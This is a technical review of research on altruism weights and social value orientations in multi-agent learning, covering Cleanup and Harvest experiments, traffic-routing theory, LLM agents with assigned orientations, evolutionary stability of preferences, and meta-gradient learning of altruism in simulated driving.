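In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, an overview of a DeepMind team's work, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) present the result as a benefit of heterogeneous populations and add that evolution might select for such variety. Attributing the benefit to variety requires comparing uniform and mixed populations with the same average, and the experiment allows this only at 45°.

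At 45°, variety made little difference. In Cleanup, the mixed populations earned 6.3 and the uniform ones 1.1, both close to zero. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned 764.1 and the uniform ones 665.9. If the published standard deviations describe differences between populations, that gap is about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Equality was slightly lower in the mixed populations, at 0.95 against 0.97.

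McKee and colleagues also tested the effect of spread directly by regressing each mixed population's median return on the mean and standard deviation of its angles. In HarvestPatch, the mean and standard deviation interacted (p = 0.030). Among populations with a high mean, those with more spread had slightly higher median returns, which is weak support for variety. In Cleanup, where mixed populations had looked much better, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.30). The tests covered only a narrow range of spreads, so they could have missed an effect of larger differences.

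A uniform population at 75° might have avoided the split into roles. An agent with a target of 90° comes closest to its target by earning nothing, while an agent with a target of 75° meets it by earning about 27% of what the others earn on average. The table shows the total distance from target in a group of five for each number of agents that share the apples equally while the rest earn nothing.

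| Agents who collect | All at 90° | All at 75° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 135° |
| 2 | 152° | 167° |
| 3 | 190° | 175° |
| 4 | 213° | 168° |
| 5 | 225° | 150° |

At 90°, each agent that stops collecting brings the group closer to its targets. At 75°, the total distance from the targets first rises as agents stop collecting, and having a single collector is only slightly better than having everyone collect. The calculation leaves out the reward from apples, which agents at both angles still receive, so it shows only the direction of the social preference's effect. Still, it suggests that moving from 90° to 75° could have made the rewards more equal without any variety in the population.

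Other experiments also suggest that high but incomplete altruism can work in uniform groups, including the pairs trained by Wei and colleagues and the groups of seven that Willis and colleagues got to cooperate in Cleanup at around 67° to 72°. Both studies used other formulas and groups with fixed membership, so we cannot infer from them how 30 uniform agents at 75° would have behaved. Training such populations, along with mixed ones that have the same mean and a wider range of spreads, would answer the question.

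### Unequally altruistic drivers

In the theory of traffic routing, it is possible to hold the average fixed and change only the spread. The usual model treats traffic as a continuous flow in which no single car matters. If x units of traffic use a road, each car on it takes a time ℓ(x). A selfish driver chooses the route with the shortest travel time. An altruistic driver also counts the delay it causes to others, so that its perceived cost of using a road is

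ℓ(x) + β · x · ℓ′(x)

Here ℓ′(x) is the rate at which extra traffic slows the road, and β is the driver's altruism weight. At β = 1, drivers count the delay they cause others as heavily as their own. If all drivers do so, total delay is as low as possible.

Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, proved that if every driver has the same positive weight β, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β on any network, under mild conditions on the delays. For delays that increase linearly with traffic, they found a tighter limit of 4/(3 + 2β − β²), which falls from 4/3 for selfish drivers to 1 for full altruists. When drivers' weights differ, they showed that the 1/β limit still holds if β is the average weight, but only on networks of parallel roads between two points.

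In *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) worked out how the spread of altruism weights affects the upper limit on total delay when drivers choose among parallel roads. For a given average weight, the limit is lowest when all drivers are equally altruistic and highest when some are fully altruistic and the rest fully selfish. With linear delays and an average weight β of 0.5, total delay is at most 6.7% above the minimum if every driver has a weight of 0.5, and at most 14.3% above it if half have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 0. The mixed population has the higher limit because raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 removes most of the possible loss, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes only the remainder. These are worst-case limits, and a mixed population need not reach its limit on a particular network.

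Cleanup may work differently, because its returns were about six times as high at an average of 75° as at 60°. If a small increase in altruism has such a large effect, agents above the average could add more to returns than those below it take away, so varying the weights around that average could raise returns.

On more complicated networks, mixed altruism can be worse than no altruism. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) gives an example with three parallel roads and two units of traffic. In its simplest version, road A always takes 2 hours, road C always takes 1 hour, and road B takes x hours when x units of traffic use it. All drivers can use roads A and B, but only half can use road C.

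If everyone is selfish, the restricted drivers take road B and the others take road C. Each trip lasts 1 hour, for a total of 2. If the restricted drivers become altruistic, then with one unit of traffic on road B they count 1 hour for their own trip and 1 hour for the delay they cause, so they are indifferent between roads A and B. They may therefore move to road A to spare the others. The selfish drivers then move from road C to road B and fill it again.

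| Drivers | Road A | Road B | Road C | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All altruistic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half altruistic, worst equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The altruists now take twice as long, and nobody arrives sooner. They are indifferent between roads A and B in this version, but the outcome does not depend on the tie. If road A took 1.9 hours, they would prefer it, and the total would be 2.9. The harm disappears when all drivers are altruistic, because those with access to road C then stay on it.

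*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) proves that a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers can cause up to 50% more total delay than an entirely selfish population. This bound applies to linear delays on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The worst case occurs when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic. The possible increase shrinks as the population becomes more uniform, to at most 10% when either 10% or 90% of drivers are altruists. It grows when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If delays rise with the fourth power of traffic, a half-altruistic population can have three times the delay of a selfish one.

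Hill and Brown found that more altruists never increase total delay if the network is series-parallel, both kinds of driver have access to the same routes, and drivers can use every route that the roads allow. Equal access alone is not enough. In their other example, both kinds of driver can use the same routes, but one combination of connecting roads is closed to everyone, and making half of the drivers altruistic raises the total delay from 4 to 5.

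These results are about equilibria with a continuous flow of traffic, whereas McKee and colleagues studied learning in groups of five. When each player is large enough to affect the others noticeably, even uniform altruism can make the worst case worse. Chen and colleagues report that with linear delays and finitely many players, the price of anarchy rises from 2.5 when all players are selfish to 3 when all are fully altruistic. An altruist may stay on a bad route because switching would hurt others, so more bad arrangements are stable.

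The routing examples point to a risk for mixed populations in games like HarvestPatch. If an altruist leaves the last apple in a patch and a selfish agent then eats it, the altruist has given up an apple and the patch still dies. In Cleanup, by contrast, an altruist's cleaning adds apples no matter who eats them.

### Language models with assigned orientations

Researchers have also begun to give different social value orientations to agents built on large language models, usually by describing the orientation in the prompt, without further training. One reason is that such agents otherwise behave too much alike. In *Same Method, Different Task*, a 2026 study of social simulation, 540 agents with no assigned preferences drew on a resource. The same cooperative type made up 92% of the agents built on Claude, 100% of those built on Llama and 95% of those built on Nova.

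None of the 540 took as much as possible. For 141 of them, taking a lot was the only way to stay solvent, and it left nobody else worse off, yet 22% to 32% of these 141 went insolvent. This uniformity may come from the models' tendency to repeat their most likely answer, since the study did not try varied personas.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested whether assigning social value orientations to LLMs restores some of the variety found in people. They used the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. The player who ends the game gets 75% of the pot and the partner gets 25%. If both players pass until the end, they get nothing in one version and half the pot each in the other.

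The team gave eight language models 56 sets of answers from people who had taken the SVO test, and weighted each model's choices by how common those answers were. They compared the probability of ending the game at each turn with data from more than 160 people per version. The average error fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version that ends with nothing and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version that ends with an equal split. Averaged over the models, the reductions were 25% and 36%.

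Models assigned higher orientation angles were less likely to end the game, except on the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where passing would hurt both players. Even with assigned orientations, only two of the eight models were closer to human behaviour than a coin flip in that version, compared with five in the other.

The models did not have stable orientations of their own. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when asked for its own choices and as prosocial when asked to predict a participant's. Reversing the order of the options also changed the models' scores. Saponara and colleagues asked for each decision separately, so no two models played each other. Their mixed population is a weighted average of individual answers, which cannot show how agents with different orientations affect one another.

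In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had agents play Port of Mars together, a game in which five settlers divide their time between earning points and maintaining the shared systems that keep the colony alive. All the players ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. In a first check with plain personality descriptions, players described as selfish scored 8.8 points and spent 8.3 blocks of time on the shared systems, while those described as cooperative scored 3.7 points and spent 40.8 blocks. The main experiments assigned social value orientation (SVO) angles and gave some groups leaders.

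*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study found less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping their colony alive, perhaps because they were better at pressing others to contribute. Faulkner and colleagues built a different test, in which a group harvests a shared resource that regrows by a random factor each round. Four candidates propose harvesting policies, and voters with no assigned orientation elect one of them.

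The candidates' angles came from one of three mixes. A balanced mix had one altruistic, one prosocial, one individualistic and one competitive candidate, while the other two leaned towards altruism or competition. Electing leaders increased the group's welfare by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%, and voters most often chose candidates who wanted to maximise the group's reward. These gains measure the effect of elections, not the effect of the mix of orientations.

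*Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) compared trading agents set to be prosocial with trading agents set to be "proself". The prosocial agents usually delivered what they had promised and ended with average resources of 343.0. The proself agents often delivered less than they had promised and averaged 300.3, with more variation among agents. The comparison changes the level of altruism, as in the uniform populations of McKee and colleagues, and does not test the effect of variety at a given level.

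## Which weights survive when they are inherited and selected

McKee and colleagues assigned each agent a weight, which it kept however little it earned. Under selection, agents that earn more leave more copies, and each copy inherits its parent's weight, sometimes with a change. Altruists could die out because they give up reward for others. In theory, whether they do depends mainly on whether partners can tell how altruistic an agent is and whether altruists meet each other more often than they would by chance.

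Economists have studied this question since the early 1990s using what they call the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents choose the actions that maximise their effective reward, but they reproduce according to their extrinsic reward, which economists call material payoff. Selection therefore affects weights only through the behaviour they produce. A weight is evolutionarily stable if, in a population where almost every agent has it, a rare mutant with any other weight earns less extrinsic reward than the rest.

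### Visible weights

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, analysed a game in which two players each choose a level of effort x. Player i's payoff is

πᵢ = xᵢ(k + m xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here k is a positive constant, and m, between −1 and 1, measures how the partner's effort affects the return to a player's own effort. If m is positive, efforts are complements, because each player's work makes the other's more productive. If m is negative, they are substitutes, as when two boats fish the same lake. The same formula describes two competing firms. 鵜野 explains in *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a Japanese review of the paper, that m is positive when the firms set prices and negative when they set quantities.

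Each player maximises its own payoff plus α times the other's:

Vᵢ = πᵢ + αᵢ πⱼ

To find the best effort, differentiate Vᵢ with respect to xᵢ and set the result to zero. This gives k + m xⱼ − 2xᵢ + αᵢ m xⱼ = 0, or

xᵢ = [k + (1 + αᵢ) m xⱼ] / 2

An altruist works harder than a selfish player when their efforts are complements, because its work helps the partner, and less hard when they are substitutes, because its work harms the partner.

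Next, consider how a small change in a player's weight affects its own payoff. The change alters the player's effort, and this has two effects:

- An extra unit of effort changes the player's payoff directly by k + m xⱼ − 2xᵢ. At the player's chosen effort, this equals −αᵢ m xⱼ.
- The partner, who knows the player's weight, responds by changing its own effort by (1 + αⱼ)m/2. Each unit of the partner's effort is worth m xᵢ to the player.

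At a stable weight, the two effects cancel:

αᵢ m xⱼ = m xᵢ · (1 + αⱼ) m / 2

In a uniform population, both players have the same weight and choose the same effort, so this reduces to α = (1 + α)m/2, and therefore

α = m / (2 − m)

At m = 0.5, the stable weight is 1/3, a social value orientation of 18.4°. At m = −0.5, it is −0.2, or −11.3°, which is mild spite. As m approaches 1, the stable weight approaches 1, which means a player counts its own and the other player's payoffs equally.

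The table shows why altruism can spread when m = 0.5 and k = 10.

| Player's weight | Partner's weight | Player's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 44.6 | 46.5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 51.0 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

An altruist with a selfish partner earns 44.6, less than the partner's 46.5. But when altruists are rare, selfish players nearly always meet each other and earn 44.4, so the altruist does better than the average selfish player. Once a weight of 1/3 is common, a selfish mutant earns 46.5 while the others earn 46.9. Full altruism would give everyone 50, but it is unstable because a selfish mutant would earn 51.0.

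When efforts are substitutes, selection favours spite because a spiteful player's extra effort leads its partner to cut back. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) works through the fishing case with k = 10 and m = −0.5. Two selfish fishers each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. If one fisher instead has a weight of −1/2, it raises its effort to 4.52 and its selfish partner cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful fisher then earns 16.02 and the partner 14.98. Spite spreads until the weight reaches −0.2, where everyone earns 15.6, less than when all were selfish.

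Bester and Güth allowed only weights from 0 to 1, so they found selfishness to be stable whenever m was negative. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* credits Bolle and Possajennikov, in separate papers from 2000, with extending the model to include spite. Alger reports that Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel later showed that pure selfishness can be invaded in a broad class of games where players can see each other's preferences.

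Learning agents do not normally see each other's weights. But an agent that trains with the same partner for long enough adapts to the behaviour its partner's weights produce, which can have a similar effect to seeing them. This may explain Peysakhovich and Lerer's finding that making one player prosocial in the stag hunt could raise that player's own long-run reward.

### Hidden weights

If partners cannot see a player's weight, they base their effort on what a typical member of the population does. A mutant's weight then has no effect on its partner's effort, leaving only the direct effect, which is zero only when α is zero. In a randomly matched population, the stable weight is therefore 0 for any value of m.

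Suppose everyone has a hidden weight of 1/3 in the game with m = 0.5. They all choose an effort of 7.5 and earn 46.9. A selfish mutant lowers its effort to 6.9 and earns 47.3, because its partner does not know it has met a mutant and still puts in 7.5. Hidden spite also fails because the partner cannot see it. A spiteful fisher earns less by overfishing, and its partner does not hold back in response.

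Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied hidden preferences in a more general setting. According to an abstract of the work, selfish preferences are globally stable in a large set of environments when players cannot see each other's preferences. When players can see them and interact in subgroups, other preferences can displace selfish ones, and can do so from any starting point if the subgroups are large enough.

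Ely and Yilankaya (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) let evolution select among all possible preferences, including ones that no altruism weight can represent. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) summarises the 2007 result for games with a finite number of options. If preferences are hidden and matching is random, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the material payoffs, and any strict Nash equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by switching) can be stable.

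This result restricts behaviour more than preferences. An altruism weight can persist if it never changes what an agent does. In one round of Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma, for example, agents at 10° and 0° both always defect, so they earn the same and selection has no effect on which is more common. In the stag hunt, a population of hunters can include many weights because selfish players also hunt when their partners do.

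### Meeting one's own kind

Alger and Weibull kept preferences hidden but dropped the assumption of random matching. Their index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that a member of a rare type is matched with another member of that type. It is 0 under random matching and 1 if everyone meets only their own type. For siblings who each copy the values of one randomly chosen parent, it is 1/2.

Assortment can also arise without family ties. In one of their examples, a business school teaches a new ethic to a class of 100, and 40 students adopt it. If graduates have a 50% chance of choosing a business partner from their own class, σ is about 0.2, even though nobody can see anyone else's values.

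Suppose the population plays strategy x and a rare mutant plays y. The mutant meets its own type with probability σ, so on average it earns

(1 − σ) · π(y, x) + σ · π(y, y)

where π(y, x) is the payoff from playing y against x. The population can keep mutants out if x is itself the best choice of y in this expression. Alger and Weibull showed that selection favours agents who maximise

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

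with κ equal to σ. They call such an agent *homo moralis* and κ its degree of morality. The agent gives some weight to its own payoff against what the partner actually does, and some to the payoff it would get if the partner did the same as it does.

*Homo moralis* is not an altruist in the sense used here, because its formula does not include the partner's payoff, but it often behaves like one. In Alger and Weibull's example of a prisoner's dilemma, which adds 2 to every payoff in Melting Pot's version, *homo moralis* always defects when κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates when κ is at least 2/3. An altruism weight has the same two thresholds, which correspond to angles of 14.0° and 33.7°. In Bester and Güth's game, a population of altruists with α = σ would choose the same effort as *homo moralis*.

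The difference matters when players need to do different things. Alger and Weibull give an example, suggested by Ariel Rubinstein, in which two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same option, both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose a visitor arrives in a country where everyone plays A. A selfish visitor and an altruistic one would both play B, which gives the local player 2 and the visitor 1. A fully moral visitor would flip a coin, because that strategy would work best if everyone used it. This gives the local player 1 and the visitor 0.5 on average. Cleanup also needs some players to clean while others collect, so results about *homo moralis* may not carry over to altruists there.

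The stable α depends on the game, through m, when weights are visible, but the stable κ depends only on who meets whom when preferences are hidden. Alger and Weibull conclude that the same person could be quite moral towards family and quite selfish in a market. Most experiments with populations of learning agents match partners at random, and the theory predicts that selection on individual reward will then favour selfish behaviour.

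### Friendliness on a grid

Geography is a simple source of assortment, because offspring that settle near their parents end up with relatives as neighbours. Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, simulated this with 540 agents on a 30 by 30 grid. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with everyone in the eight surrounding squares. Two cooperators each received 1, and two defectors each received 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector received 1.1 and the cooperator lost 1.

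Agents chose the action that would have scored highest given what their neighbours did in the previous round. The score was (1 − ρ) times the agent's own payoff plus ρ times its neighbours' average payoff, where ρ, the agent's "friendliness", is an altruism weight from 0 to 1. In each round, 5% of agents died at random, and offspring of the survivors replaced them. Survivors reproduced in proportion to their material payoffs. Offspring inherited their parent's ρ except in 5% of births, when it mutated to a random lower value four times out of five and to a random higher value otherwise.

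All the agents started out selfish and defected. When offspring moved to random empty squares, the population stayed selfish. When offspring settled in the nearest empty square, friendliness and cooperation stayed low at first, then rose suddenly within a few generations.

The change is fast because of agents with intermediate weights. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates unconditionally if ρ is above 0.476 (42.3°) and never cooperates if ρ is below 0.048 (2.9°). Between these values, it cooperates if enough of its neighbours do. Among defectors, such agents defect too, so their weights don't lower their payoffs. When a mutation produces an unconditional cooperator nearby, its neighbours may start to cooperate, then their neighbours, and the cluster begins to out-reproduce the defectors around it.

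This cascade depends on the payoffs. An agent gains only 0.1 by exploiting a cooperator but loses 1 by being exploited, so it takes much less altruism to remove greed (the incentive to exploit a cooperator) than fear (the incentive to avoid being exploited). Once greed is gone, the game works like a stag hunt, and one cooperator gives its neighbours a reason to cooperate. Altruism turns Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma into Chicken instead, where one cooperator would give its neighbours a reason to defect. Grund and colleagues still saw the transition when they raised the payoff for exploiting a cooperator to about 1.3, but fear is much stronger than greed even at that level.

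On average, the mutation rule lowers friendliness only when the parent's ρ is above 0.2, which is already well within the range of conditional cooperation. When ρ is below 0.2, mutation tends to raise friendliness. But mutation alone cannot explain the result, since populations with the same mutation rule stayed selfish when offspring moved to random squares.

The agents ended up with a broad range of weights, which Grund and colleagues compare with the variety that Murphy and colleagues measured in people. Mutation is a simpler explanation for this range than selection favouring varied populations. Once all of an agent's neighbours cooperate, it will cooperate at any ρ above 0.048. Agents with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 then earn the same, so mutation can spread the weights out even if variety has no benefit. The published distribution is also an average over 100 runs, which can look broader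 than the distribution in any single run.

### Reward networks for learning agents

Agents on the grid choose between two actions by a fixed rule, but in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) applied selection to agents that had to learn Cleanup and Harvest from what they saw on the screen. They trained populations of 50 agents in groups of five, with episodes of 1,000 steps, and ran 500 episodes in parallel.

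Each agent trained on its extrinsic reward plus a social reward calculated by a very small neural network. The network took five inputs, one per player, which tracked how much reward each player had recently received. It had two hidden units, so evolution set only 14 numbers: ten input weights, two biases and two output weights. Agents learned their behaviour by reinforcement learning, while selection changed the reward network much more slowly. The training system replaced unsuccessful agents with copies of successful ones and sometimes shifted a number in the reward network by 0.1.

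Wang and colleagues compared choosing an episode's players at random with ranking agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouping those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking used the time an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it used how far the agent's return had fallen below the group's average.

Another version used a shared reward network. Reward networks formed a separate population, and all five players in an episode used the same one. Selection of policies still depended on each player's own return, but selection of reward networks depended on the return of the whole group.

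| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | No improvement | No improvement |
| One per agent | Random | No improvement | Moderately better |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | High | High |
| Shared, selected on group return | Random | High | High |

In Harvest, a group scores 400 when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The results agree well with the theory of hidden preferences. When agents were matched at random and selected on individual return, their individual reward networks tended to evolve to be selfish. Grouping cooperative agents together made a large difference only if the agents also had reward networks for selection to act on. The best groups did about as well as the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues (2018), whose weights came from a systematic search over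 a range of values (a grid search).

Some networks took as input the future rewards each player expected instead of the rewards it had recently received. These networks did worse and were less stable, probably because agents first had to learn to make good predictions. In Harvest, they also led to less equal rewards and more use of the punishment beam.

### Different weights for Cleanup and Harvest

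The shared networks evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended up near zero, so only one unit was active. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple preference in which an agent finds it rewarding when others receive rewards. In Harvest, both output weights became large, with opposite signs. The researchers suggest that Harvest needed a more complex preference to stop players from taking too many apples.

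Two units with opposite signs can make an agent benefit from others' success up to a point and lose from it beyond that. One unit can add reward as recent harvests rise, while the other starts to subtract reward once harvests pass a certain level. No single altruism weight can express this preference, because a fixed weight changes the reward by the same amount for every apple.

The input weights were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Since players met at random, there was no advantage in treating them differently by position. These networks cannot be converted into angles, so they do not show whether selection would produce anything near the 75° average of McKee and colleagues' best populations in Cleanup. However, they suggest that the best social preference differs between games, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason to evolve preferences instead of setting them by hand.

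### Selecting on the group's return

One objection to the shared network is that selection keeps the reward networks that produce the highest group return, so high group returns are unsurprising. On this view, the method automatically searches for the weights that a designer would otherwise have picked, and it does not explain how altruism could survive among self-interested agents.

The objection is largely right about the shared network, but mainly because the network is shared. All five players use the same network, so the group's return is always five times their average individual return, and selecting networks by either measure would rank them in the same order. A generous network is protected because it never appears in the same episode as a selfish one. In Alger and Weibull's terms, the matching of reward networks is perfectly assortative (σ = 1).

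The objection is weaker against the version with individual networks and sorted groups, where selection acted only on individual return. But that version needs a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which the experimenters designed separately for each game. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents usually have no such honest signal, and they developed the shared network partly to avoid needing one.

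They suggest that a shared network may represent a "cultural norm" in people. A norm can spread because groups that follow it do well, regardless of how well particular members do. They also point to bacteria that take up genes from their surroundings and so come to share a trait with unrelated neighbours. They accept that the model is not a standard case of group selection, because policies constantly switch between reward networks.

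The process described in this reply could produce selection on group return, but the experiment leaves out the hardest part, which is that real members of a group can ignore its norm and benefit from others who follow it. No agent could do this in the shared design, because the training system gave every agent in the episode the same reward network. An experiment in which agents could inherit a tendency to reject the shared network would test whether the norm can survive free riders.

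### Reputation in Cleanup

Visibility, which is important in the theory, also affects how people play Cleanup. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had 120 people play in groups of five. In one condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the other, all the other players looked the same and their contributions were hidden. People cleaned significantly more in the first condition, and their groups earned significantly more.

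The team then built learning agents that cared about their reputation. If c is an agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average, the agent received an extra reward of

−a · max(c̄ − c, 0) − b · max(c − c̄, 0)

Each agent drew a, its penalty for cleaning less than average, from between 2.4 and 3.0, and b, its penalty for cleaning more than average, from between 0.16 and 0.20. The penalty for cleaning less was therefore about 15 times as large. These agents also cleaned more and earned more when they could identify each other. Both people and agents shared the work by taking turns at the river, and the groups that took turns most earned the most.

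These weights apply to contributions, whereas altruism weights apply to rewards. The team argues that this difference matters because agents that respond only to how rewards are distributed, including those of McKee and colleagues, should cooperate just as well when they are anonymous. Partners in Bester and Güth's theory respond to a player's preferences, but people in this experiment could see only past actions, and that was enough to change how much they contributed. The team set the ranges for a and b by hand, so the experiment does not show whether selection would produce a concern for reputation.

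### When selection splits a population

Most theorists in this area look for a single stable weight. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, show that selection can also turn a population with one shared weight into one with a mix of weights. In their model, random groups of n players produce a public good, and each player adds the other group members' payoffs, multiplied by its weight λ, to its own. Players know each other's weights. Players with higher material payoffs are more likely to have their weights copied, with small random changes.

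A number s sets how far efforts complement each other. At s = 0, one player's effort can fully replace another's. As s rises, the group's output depends more on its least active members. With the settings that Cheikbossian and Peña used in their simulations, selection first moves the population towards

λ = (s − 0.5) / (0.5n + s − 0.5)

What happens next depends on s and on the size of the group.

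| Group size | s | Weight reached | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.17 | Stays uniform, altruistic |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.25 | Stays uniform, spiteful |
| 2 | 0.16 | −0.52 | Splits into several types |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.67 | Splits into several types |
| 4 | 0.16 | −0.20 | Stays uniform, spiteful |

Selection favors spite when one player's effort can easily replace another's, because a player known to do little gets its partners to do more. If replacement is easy enough, the population reaches a weight at which mutants with slightly higher or slightly lower weights both get higher payoffs than everyone else, so the population splits. In simulations with 5,000 agents and 20,000 generations, distinct types coexisted after the split. In larger groups, a split is less likely and the weights are closer to zero, because one player's reputation has less effect on what the others do.

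This is a clearer case of selection producing variety than the grid simulation, where differences in weight may have had no effect. But the population splits only after it has become spiteful, whereas the agents that did well in Cleanup were mostly strong altruists. Cheikbossian and Peña could not work out mathematically how the types develop after the split, so they simulated that stage.

They also re-examined Bester and Güth's game, following a 2025 analysis by Lehmann and Mullon. For nonzero m between −1 and 1, they found that gradual evolution leads to a weight of m/(2 − m) and the population then stays uniform. The population would split only if m were below −2, which is outside the range Bester and Güth considered. The classic result therefore holds for Bester and Güth's game but not for every game with visible weights.

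Weights can also change without reproduction or copying. In *The pursuit of happiness* (Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2026), people gradually adjust how much they care about each neighbour, following the gradient of their own happiness. A person's happiness combines their material payoff, their neighbours' happiness and a fixed baseline for their circumstances. People tend to care more about those who are happier than they are, and the well-off tend to be selfish. Spite can appear only if at least one person's baseline is negative, and it is directed at the worst off. Poor conditions can therefore produce spite even when it brings no material advantage.

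## Learning one distribution of weights for a whole population

Selection finds good weights by copying those that did well, which takes many generations. If the results of training change smoothly with the weights, a trainer can instead calculate which way to adjust them. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) did this for simulated traffic in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*. Their method, CoPO, learns the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution rather than a separate weight for each vehicle. Each vehicle draws its social value orientation from that distribution when it enters the road.

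### Five traffic scenes

The vehicles drove in five scenes in the driving simulator MetaDrive, listed here with the number of vehicles at the start: a roundabout (40), an intersection without traffic lights (30), a tollgate where each vehicle must stop for three seconds (40), a road with a bottleneck (20) and a parking lot (10). Each vehicle controlled its own steering and acceleration. It earned reward for progress along its route, with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. A crashed vehicle stayed in place for two seconds, so one crash could cause others.

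Before learning a distribution, Peng and colleagues checked whether the weight made any difference. In a simpler roundabout, they drew each vehicle's angle uniformly from 0° to 90° in every episode and gave it to the policy as an input, so that one policy learned to drive at every angle. They then tested the trained vehicles with all of them set to the same angle, one angle at a time. The success rate peaked at an angle between the two extremes. This result concerns the best shared level of altruism, not the best mix of levels.

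*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, another paper from 2021, also found that an intermediate angle gave the safest and smoothest traffic. CoPO automates the search for the best angle, which is slow by hand and has to be repeated for every road layout.

### The policy step and the meta-gradient

A vehicle with angle φ trains on the linear mix, in which "the others" are only the vehicles currently within 10 metres. Angles can range from −90° to 90°, so the method could also learn competitive weights.

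Training alternates between two levels. The lower level improves the policy. For each action, the trainer estimates the advantage, which is how much better things went than expected, once for the vehicle's own reward and once for its neighbours'. It combines the two with cos φ and sin φ and makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely. If p stands for the numbers in the policy network and C for the mixed reward that the vehicles expect to earn, the step is

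p_new = p_old + α · dC/dp

where α is the step size.

The upper level changes the distribution of angles to raise G, the total extrinsic reward of all vehicles. The angles do not appear in G, so they can affect it only through the policy they produce. The chain rule splits this influence into two factors:

dG/dφ = (dG/dp_new) · (dp_new/dφ)

In words, the effect of the angle on everyone's reward is the effect of the policy on everyone's reward times the effect of the angle on the policy. This product is the meta-gradient. The second factor follows from the policy step. If g_own and g_near are the gradients of the vehicle's own reward and its neighbours' reward with respect to p, then

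dp_new/dφ = α · (−sin φ · g_own + cos φ · g_near)

Suppose there are only two cars, and a single number, p, sets how readily a car gives way. Each unit increase in p lowers the driver's reward by 1 and raises the other car's by 3, so the average reward of the two rises by 1. The angle starts at 0° and α is 0.1.

- The policy step changes p by 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, so the car learns to give way less.
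- A small increase in φ would change that step by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 per radian.
- The meta-gradient is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. It is positive, so the angle should rise. With a step size of 0.5 for the angle, φ becomes 0.15 radians, or 8.6°.
- If the gradients stay the same, the next policy step changes p by 0.1 × (−0.989 + 0.149 × 3) = −0.054, about half as much as before.

Once φ passes 18.4°, where tan φ = 1/3, the car starts learning to yield more. The angle stops rising when further yielding no longer increases the average reward.

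The full method applies the same calculation to the mean and standard deviation of the distribution and averages it over all vehicles. Vehicles enter and leave the road, so the trainer credits each one with the average reward of all vehicles on the road while it is there. These credits add up to the total reward. The calculation covers the effect of only one policy update, so it can miss a weight that helps only after long training.

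### Success, safety and efficiency

Peng and colleagues compared CoPO with three selfish learners: a plain one, one that used information about nearby vehicles when estimating advantages, and one that trained with a quarter of the traffic at first and the full amount later. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations, averaged over eight runs. The last three rows show variants used to test parts of the method.

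| Training | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Selfish, with neighbour information | 64.3 | 67.7 | 81.1 | 67.4 | 54.0 |
| Selfish, traffic added gradually | 65.5 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 68.8 | 60.6 |
| CoPO | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |
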